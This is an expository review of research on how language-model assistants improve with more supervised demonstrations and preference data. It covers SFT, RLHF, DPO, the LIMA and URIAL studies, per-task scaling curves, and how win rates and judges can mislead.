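# How assistant behaviour improves with more demonstration and preference data

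## How assistants learn from demonstrations and preferences, and how returns to data are measured

Pretraining adjusts the parameters of a large language model until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across a vast body of raw text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer requests. Given a request for a recipe, it may produce the recipe, or five more requests in the same style. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into an assistant. Lai, Liu and colleagues note in *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that this phase traditionally took only a minor share of the total training computation.

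Developers train assistants on two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer, which the model learns to reproduce. A comparison is a prompt with two answers, one of them labelled as preferred. Developers have used as few as a thousand demonstrations and as many as millions of examples, at very different cost. The measured improvement from more data depends a good deal on how one counts the data and what one measures.

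### From base model to assistant

The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked sampled answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the assistant generated answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Using a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The amount of data has since grown. *Tülu 3* (Lambert,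 Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used 939,344 prompts in the first step alone.

That first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y made of T tokens, it minimises

L_SFT = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1, …, T

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a token. The loss rewards the model for giving high probability to each successive token of the demonstration. Trainers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, as Meta did for its second family of open models in *Llama 2* (2023). Nothing in the formula separates a better answer from a worse one: every demonstrated token is a target, mistakes included. Nor do the answers have to come from people. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), many of the SFT targets are synthetic, the output of a model.

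Comparisons supply the missing signal, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The standard way to turn such judgements into a score is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that a judge prefers answer y_c to answer y_r with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

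L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The reward model's training loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the scores have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

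The reward model then stands in for the judges. RLHF adjusts the assistant to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over its own sampled answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives to the whole answer, π_ref is the same quantity for the SFT model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from that start. The price matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Training too hard against it leads to overoptimization: the score rises while true quality falls. Rejection sampling is a simpler use of the same scores. The developers sample several answers per prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune on it with the ordinary SFT loss.

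Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective above, whose ideal solution has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

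L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) falls when the assistant raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the SFT model, by more than that of the rejected one. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the assistant currently orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The Llama 3 recipe adds the SFT loss on the preferred answers at a weight of 0.2, which counteracts this effect.

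Much of the recent growth in post-training comes from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the results of mathematics problems. This method uses neither demonstrations nor preferences, and its returns are a separate subject.

### Three shapes of returns

Returns to scale are the slope of a measure against data size, or how many points of win rate or accuracy an assistant gains from a given amount of additional data. Because the datasets differ in size by a factor of a thousand, people usually state the slope per doubling or per tenfold increase. Most claims about returns fit one of three simple curves.

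Under a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the score by 1,000^0.1, which is almost exactly 2, and a single doubling adds about 7 per cent. Under a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same number of points, so the ten doublings between a thousand and a million examples add ten times as many points as the first doubling alone. The third curve has a ceiling: S = S_max(1 − e^(−D/1000)), where D is the number of examples. The score reaches 63 per cent of the ceiling at 1,000 examples, 86 per cent at 2,000 and 99 per cent at 5,000. The table below sets all three curves to an invented score of 40 at 1,000 examples.

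| Examples | Power law, exponent 0.1 | Logarithmic, 4 points per doubling | Saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 5,000 | 47.0 | 49.3 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 50.4 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| 100,000 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 63.3 |

The saturating curve is well ahead at 10,000 examples but far behind at a million, so a study that stops early can rank two behaviours in the wrong order. The other two curves are never more than 3.4 points apart between a thousand and a million examples, which makes them hard to distinguish in real experiments. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Noise of that size also makes it harder to identify saturation, the point beyond which more data brings no *measurable* gain, because a curve that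 still climbs by a point per doubling will look flat to anyone who trains each model once.

Researchers often fit the curve to the loss instead of a score, and include a floor. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses the form L(D) = aD^b + c, where D is the number of fine-tuning data points. When b is negative, the first term shrinks as D grows, and the loss approaches the floor c, which more of the same data cannot remove. A power law with a floor also flattens, but more gradually than the exponential.

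### What counts as an amount of data

The D on the horizontal axis involves several choices, including the unit of data. The most common unit is the example, but examples vary enormously in length. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, or about 750,000 tokens. Answers from the how-to site wikiHow averaged 1,811 tokens, while those from a collection of language tasks averaged 92. WikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples, which works out to more than half of the answer tokens. Tokens per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23 across the four customer datasets used in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a study done at Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure.

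Counting tokens does not solve the problem of measuring data size. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that many short examples and a few long ones can give very different results for the same number of tokens, so it splits the total into the number of examples times their average length. Its experiments only cover models of up to one billion parameters. The weight given to long answers also depends on how the training code averages the loss. If it averages over all tokens in a batch, an answer of 1,800 tokens has twenty times the weight of one of 90; if it averages within each answer first, they count equally. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used library switched between the two methods without warning, and they chose to weight every token equally.

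Preference data can be counted by comparisons or by unique prompts. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers were ranked for each. These comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together. Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of extra comparisons for DPO by pairing up more of the answers to the same 64,000 prompts, and found that 383,000 comparisons performed about as well on average as 64,000. This suggests that the number of different prompts is a better measure of the amount of preference data than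 the number of comparisons, though the test used a single dataset.

A curve that plots performance against the number of examples also needs to state the number of training passes, or epochs, because a thousand examples seen fifteen times give the model as many training signals as fifteen thousand seen once. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the usual model of repetition in pretraining assumes that the value of each further pass decays exponentially, which puts a fixed limit on the total value of repeated data. Fine-tuning does not always follow this pattern. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates at 51,200 and trained a 7-billion-parameter base model either once on 51,200 long worked solutions or 128 times on 400 of them. The model trained on 400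 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard mathematics and science questions, partly because models trained for a single pass finished only 24 per cent of their answers within the length limit. On the Baseten company's customer tasks, by contrast, O'Neill and colleagues saw no gain in judged quality beyond about two passes, while the models became worse at following general instructions. The two results concern different tasks and budgets, and neither settles how repetition affects ordinary chat.

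### What the vertical axis measures

Researchers measure improvement in three ways. One is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers one system's answer to another's. It captures qualities that benchmarks miss, such as tone and usefulness, but it is meaningful only relative to the system being compared against. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but this fell to 71 per cent when Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt and left InstructGPT unchanged. Judges also disagree with one another; the contractors who produced the training data agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons.

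Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer, or of instructions with a checkable constraint, that the model gets right. It is reproducible but narrow. Whether training seems to have worked can depend on whether it is measured by accuracy or by win rate. When Lambert and colleagues took their 8-billion-parameter model from SFT through DPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers with a model as judge, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 per cent. Its accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed at 29.3 per cent. Their overall score averages such numbers, giving a win rate the same weight as an accuracy.

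Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing yields 50 per cent, and human disagreement keeps the achievable maximum well below 100. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labellers' preferences 72.4 per cent of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. Accuracy also depends on how similar the two answers are in quality. In *Llama 2*, the reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7 per cent of pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better" and on 54.7 per cent of those they could barely tell apart. Changing the mix of pairs would therefore change the average even if the model stayed the same. Accuracy also measures only the reward model used in training, so a gain in it is at best indirect evidence about the assistant.

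Loss on held-out demonstrations is easier to measure than any of these, and many scaling curves use it, but it is a poor substitute. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit by this measure after one pass over the data, yet human ratings kept improving with further passes. Zhou and colleagues also found that it did not track answer quality, and chose among versions of their model by hand. O'Neill and colleagues partly support its use, finding that lower loss went with higher judged quality among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, but not across model families.

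### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

The best-known prediction about these curves comes from Zhou and colleagues. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. As a claim about returns, this corresponds to the third curve in the table, with the bend near a thousand examples.

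The hypothesis does not specify how behaviour improves with more data or how many examples are enough. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition. They also find that supporters rely on three different facts: a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a few of its parameters, or with a well-designed prompt and no training. Only the first concerns the quantity of data. Measurements can test whether returns run out after the first few thousand examples and, if this is true of only some behaviours, which others keep improving.

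## What a thousand demonstrations achieve

In May 2023 Zhou and colleagues tested their hypothesis by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, on their 1,000 demonstrations. They used no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning. They named the resulting assistant LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", and compared it with commercial systems that, they note, may have had millions of real user prompts to learn from.

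### The thousand examples

Public websites supplied 750 of the examples. Four hundred were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, half on science and technology and half on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, and 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote the prompts and answers for another 200 examples, and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

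From Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the highest-rated questions, kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10, and threw out answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers on the page. They wrote their own answers in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these answers partly or fully refuse a harmful request. The prompts therefore ranged widely while the answers resembled one another, which suits a training set meant to teach a style. The figure of 1,000 understates the work involved, since wikiHow alone offered more than 240,000 articles to choose from. Zhou and colleagues concede that building such a set takes a lot of mental effort and is difficult to scale up.

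Training ran for 15 passes over the data in batches of 32 examples, or about 470 updates. The researchers chose the final version from those between the fifth and tenth passes, based on answers to 50 development prompts.

### Comparisons with commercial assistants

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues collected one answer from each system to 300 new prompts. A second group of researchers had written 230 of these, and 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and marked either one or neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

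"Equal or preferred" counts every tie in LIMA's favour. Workers judged GPT-4's answer significantly better 57 per cent of the time, and those who leaned only slightly towards it had to choose "neither", which also counted for LIMA. Given the same judging task, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own in 19 per cent of cases. That figure leaves out ties, so it gives a better idea of how often LIMA won.

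The researchers also rated LIMA's answers to 50 of the prompts without comparing them with another model's. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed 6. With a sample of 50, the 50 per cent rate of excellent answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Forty-three of the 50 prompts had a training example in a related format, such as advice or letter writing. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the researchers added 13 more to the remaining seven and analysed those 20 separately. They rated nine answers excellent and failed four, a failure rate of 20 per cent against 12 per cent in the main sample. They read this as similar performance, though 20 prompts are too few to rule out a real drop.

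### Quality, variety and quantity

The human study shows how good a model trained on one set of 1,000 examples can be, but not what more examples would have added. Zhou and colleagues investigated this in smaller experiments on LLaMA 7B. They used at least 2,000 examples each time because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. For every test prompt, they sampled five answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

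Filtering clearly helped. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Variety also seemed to help. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. The score stayed flat when they increased the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data 16-fold.

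This flat line is the study's most direct evidence that adding data soon stops helping, but the evidence is fairly weak. The experiment used only the smallest model, and all of the added data came from one source, so the larger sets contained more of the same kind of prompt. The grading scale is also a problem because its top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Once a model has learned to lay out its answers well, getting more of them right can raise its score little further.

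Two other additions had a much larger effect. LIMA's training set originally contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live test chats the model lost track of the request within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In a separate trial, six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with set headings, noticeably improved answers to other requests for structured text. One of the two published cases is a marketing plan, a type of document absent from the training data.

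Zhou and colleagues take the jump after adding 30 dialogues as support for their hypothesis, since so few examples could hardly have taught conversation from scratch. That seems right, but the same result shows that 1,000 good examples had left the model poor at an ordinary behaviour, and that 3 per cent more data of the right kind mostly fixed it. Even if a small set is enough for each behaviour, the total can keep growing with the number of behaviours the developers want.

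### Retests with other data and other judges

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), by a Meta team that included several LIMA researchers, soon reported a different result. The team started with 3,200 human-written demonstrations and a large collection of web pages. They trained a model to guess which instruction each passage of web text would answer, then had a model rate the resulting pairs and kept only the best. As they added these pairs, the win rate against DaVinci003, judged by GPT-4, kept rising, and neither LLaMA 7B nor LLaMA 65B had levelled off by 40,000 examples. Adding unfiltered pairs brought no improvement.

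The disagreement with LIMA's flat line likely arises because Li and colleagues drew their data from the whole web instead of one site and measured a win rate instead of a six-point grade. Model size cannot explain it, because both teams tested LLaMA 7B. Li and colleagues also report results for the 65-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses the same opponent and judge. LIMA won 62.7 per cent of comparisons after training on 1,000 examples, and their own model won 83.7 per cent after about 45,000. The 21-point gap shows that LIMA fell well short of what the same base model could do, but it cannot be attributed to quantity alone, because the training sets also differ in content.

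At MosaicML, a company that trained open models, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, trained two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on most of the LIMA data. They compared the results with models trained on the company's own instruction sets, which contain 56,000 to 59,000 examples, mostly short questions and answers. On LIMA's 300 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to the one trained on the full company set 60.7 per cent of the time. But the LIMA-trained models did worse on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks, above all in reading comprehension.

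When Jha and colleagues trained the 30B model on a random 1,000 of the company's 56,200 examples, it did as well on the benchmarks as the model trained on all of them, so the small number of examples did not cause the benchmark deficit. The 7B model needed 5,000. The random 1,000 were enough only for the kind of task they contained, and GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained model to the one trained on them 79.5 per cent of the time. Models trained on a mix of the two small sets did well on both measures. The researchers trained each model only once, and they did not check how much of GPT-4's preference was for the longer, bulleted answers that the LIMA data produced.

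*LIMIT* also casts doubt on the comparison with Alpaca, which seems to show 1,000 examples beating 52,000. Jha and colleagues note that the Alpaca examples came from DaVinci003. Alpaca 65B was therefore learning to imitate a system that LIMA matched or beat in 65 per cent of cases, so its defeat is better evidence about the quality of its examples than about their number.

### Prompting a base model without training it

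If training mostly selects a style that the base model already has, a well-chosen prompt might select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first checked how much alignment changes a model's choice of words. The chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly words that set an answer's tone or structure, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they clustered near the beginning.

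These percentages probably understate the effect of training. The base model predicted each token from a prefix the chat model had written, so the chat model had already determined how the response began and whether it refused. The remaining 7.8 per cent is also about one token in thirteen, and a single word such as "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then built a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. The sample answers open warmly, use a numbered list where that fits, and end with a short remark; one declines a harmful request. The base model is given this text before each new question and answers in the same style, with no change to its parameters. OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 test prompts on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer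 template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its official chat version scored 4.47. With the stronger base models, URIAL outscored the official assistants, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B.

However, the scale leaves little room to separate the best models. GPT-4 scored 4.80 on the same test, only 0.06 more than a prompted Llama 2 70B. When human annotators compared answers to 100 of the prompts, they judged 71 per cent of the Mistral pairs and 75 per cent of the Llama 2 70B pairs to be ties. In the remaining pairs, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the official assistant. Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

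### How far prompting matches fine-tuning

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave the most thorough reply in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. They ran URIAL on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10. They included newer base models than Lin and colleagues had used. The table gives some of their results.

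| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Official assistant, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Official assistant, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beats the official assistant on the first turn only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, URIAL's first-turn score rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the official assistant's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Something in Meta's later post-training added quality that three examples in a prompt did not bring out. The comparison does not show how much of this came from more data, because Meta changed much else in the recipe between the two models.

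Part of URIAL's success also came from how Lin and colleagues picked tokens. They always took the most probable one and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Zhao and colleagues got a first-turn score of 6.61 from the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score fell sharply under more random sampling, while the fine-tuned assistant's hardly changed, so fine-tuning had made good answers more reliable. Zhou and colleagues admit, however, that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead LIMA to give a weak answer, and that it is less robust than commercial products.

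A simpler explanation for the weak second-turn scores is that URIAL's three examples are all single exchanges, like LIMA's first thousand. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-up questions and answers to them, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still more than a point below the official assistant's.

Zhao and colleagues then gave prompting and fine-tuning the same demonstrations, from three up to 4,000, from a carefully built synthetic dataset called SkillMix. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods scored nearly the same on the first turn up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better at first, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up with the best prompt. Fine-tuning did better on the second turn for both models, even though its examples had only one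 turn, and on Mistral it came close to the official assistant. These results suggest that, in a single exchange, a good prompt can replace the first few dozen demonstrations, and sometimes the first couple of thousand. Fine-tuning also kept improving beyond 1,000 examples with good data.

Several results fit the view that the ability to answer questions is largely in place before post-training begins. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's prompt, leaving only the answers, Mistral's score hardly changed (6.94 against 6.99). When they paired each answer with the wrong question, it dropped to 5.04. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that base models learn to follow instructions when trained on answers alone, and even when trained on a single narrow task such as writing poems. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that a suitable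 prompt could lead the Llama 2 and Mistral base models to produce answers very similar to those of their aligned versions.

It is less certain how recent base models learned to answer like assistants, because their web training text may include the output of earlier assistants. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), this cannot be ruled out for Llama or Mistral. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot answers has in effect already seen demonstrations, and three more in a prompt may only bring out what it learned from them. Any count of the examples a newer base model needs may therefore omit those it saw in pretraining. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), covers prompting alongside methods that adjust the choice of tokens or correct finished answers.

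## Which abilities stop improving early and which keep improving

A single chat score mixes several abilities, so it can level off while one of them is still improving. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, 2024) therefore trained base models on one kind of task at a time and scored each model on a benchmark for that task. On all four kinds of task, accuracy rose with the number of training examples, though at very different rates.

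### A separate curve for each task

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested the base models before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned them on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, leaving out the larger sizes where a dataset was too small. Each training run made three passes over the data.

The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. SubQA supplied "multi-hop" questions, which need two facts in sequence. One asks what government post an actress held but identifies her only by a film role. The researchers tested coding with HumanEval+, which runs the model's programs against tests, and instruction following with IFEval, whose prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. For instruction following, they compared two training sets. Conifer's prompts are full of explicit constraints,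 while Dolly's are ordinary requests, such as how to take up running.

Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a power law, P = aD^(1/b), to each set of scores, where P is accuracy in per cent and D is the number of examples. The constant a is the predicted score after one example, and a larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or 1.35. The table gives the relative rise in score for each tenfold increase in data, calculated in this way from all the published coefficients for the small models.

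| Task and training set | Examples available | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | +52% | +59% | +35% |
| Multi-hop questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | +28% | +35% | +34% |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 10,000 | +38% | +14% | +10% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 5,000 | +26% | +28% | +21% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 15,000 | +17% | +16% | +12% |

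Mathematics improves fastest for all three models. The percentages in the coding row are relative to very different starting scores, so comparing them can mislead. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the fitted curves rise from 10 to 14 per cent for Llama 2 and from 36 to 40 per cent for Llama 3, so both models gain about four percentage points.

The two instruction-following rows use the same test, so the difference between them comes from the training data. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B reaches 45.7 per cent with 100 Conifer examples but needs about 3,900 Dolly examples to reach the same score. How quickly an ability improves therefore also depends on how closely the training examples resemble what the test measures.

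### How far to trust the power law

The formula fails at both ends. It gives a score of zero with no examples, although a base model can already solve some problems. It also has no upper limit, so the fitted mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B passes 100 per cent at about 278,000 examples. Actual scores must level off before that point, but the fit doesn't show where.

Even within the tested range, the data cannot distinguish a power law from other curves. The mathematics runs with any training data used 100 to 7,500 examples, a range of less than two factors of ten, and the multi-hop runs used only 100 to 2,700. A logarithmic curve drawn through the two ends of the fitted mathematics curve stays within two points of it, about the size of the differences Lambert and colleagues saw between random seeds. The exponents also vary between fits. For Llama 3 8B on multi-hop questions, the first fit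 implies a gain of 34 per cent per tenfold increase in data, while a second fit, in the part of the study that compares model sizes, implies 40 per cent.

The larger datasets also came with more training. The researchers changed the batch size with the amount of data, so a small model received 150 updates on 100 examples and about 1,400 on the full GSM8K set. Some of the gain credited to new examples may come from those extra updates, especially given how much Kopiczko and colleagues improved results by repeating a small set of worked solutions.

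It is more certain that scores keep rising than that they follow the formula. Llama 3 8B showed a similar upward trend on GSM1k, a separate set of school mathematics problems that the researchers used to check for leaked test questions, and neither memorised answers nor the choice of curve can explain that trend.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

More examples could raise accuracy just by teaching the expected format. For example, GSM8K answers work through a series of sub-questions, then give a separator and the final number. To test this explanation, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from the Llama 3 8B and 70B base models and from versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. An answer could have more than one label.

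Format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset. The answers of a model trained on 100 examples already looked right, so a reader who skimmed them might conclude that the model had learned the task.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total mistakes correlate more strongly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for Llama 3 8B in mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). This comparison adds little evidence, because each correlation rests on only four versions of the model. Nearly any wrong answer to a multi-step problem also contains a reasoning error, so the two counts would fall together anyway. The better evidence is that total mistakes kept falling after the format had stopped improving, so formatting can't explain the later gains. The models may have learned to reason better or to use an existing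 ability more reliably, and the researchers allow for both.

### When judges and accuracy disagree

A win rate can fail to show any of these later gains. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA demonstrations and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to the test questions, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study.

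| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

In mathematics, the LIMA-trained model answered 14.7 per cent of questions correctly and the task-trained model 46.5 per cent, yet the judge preferred the LIMA-trained model in almost every comparison that had a winner. The accuracy figures mean that only the task-trained model was right on at least 31.8 per cent of questions. The judge chose the LIMA-trained model on all but 15.6 per cent of questions. Even if those 15.6 per cent all fell within the 31.8 per cent, the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16 per cent of the test.

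The likely reason is style, since LIMA's demonstrations are full explanations and GSM8K's are bare calculations. But the measured accuracy gap may be somewhat too large. If the scoring program used the GSM8K separator to find answers, it will have missed some correct ones from the LIMA-trained model, whose demonstrations didn't contain that separator.

On the multi-hop questions, the judge agreed with the accuracy scores. This may be because GPT-4o can often recall the facts these questions ask about, whereas it has to redo a calculation to find an error, but the study did not test this explanation. The two rows show that win rates can be a very poor measure of skill on some tasks and a roughly accurate one on others.

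### Style without knowledge

Human judges can make the same mistake. In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reporting that the results came close to the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which users had posted publicly. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and judged the best imitation model equal to or better than ChatGPT about 70 per cent of the time.

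Workers' ratings of the imitation models levelled off quickly as Gudibande and colleagues added training data. More data did little to improve the models' scores on tests of factual recall, coding and exam questions, and sometimes lowered them. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and the workers, who were not experts in the subjects, often failed to notice the errors. In one example, the imitation model gave a tidy, authoritative answer to a question about two machine-learning algorithms, but the answer was completely inaccurate.

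Some parts of the style also took much more data to learn than others. Before training, 57 per cent of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4. The figure was 99 per cent at 20 million tokens and changed little after that. LLaMA evidently learned when to use a list far more slowly. On prompts where ChatGPT gave a list, the base model gave one 13 per cent of the time. This rose to 50 per cent after 20 million tokens, 67 per cent after 80 million and 81 per cent after 150 million. When ChatGPT answered those prompts again, it gave a list 83 per cent of the time.

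Factual accuracy did improve when the training data targeted it. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of knowledge found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy from 20 to 27 per cent, while training on the broad conversational data lowered it to 15 per cent. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. Part of the targeted data's advantage may come from its format, because the test requires an exact match and so favours a model trained to reply in a few words over one trained to write paragraphs.

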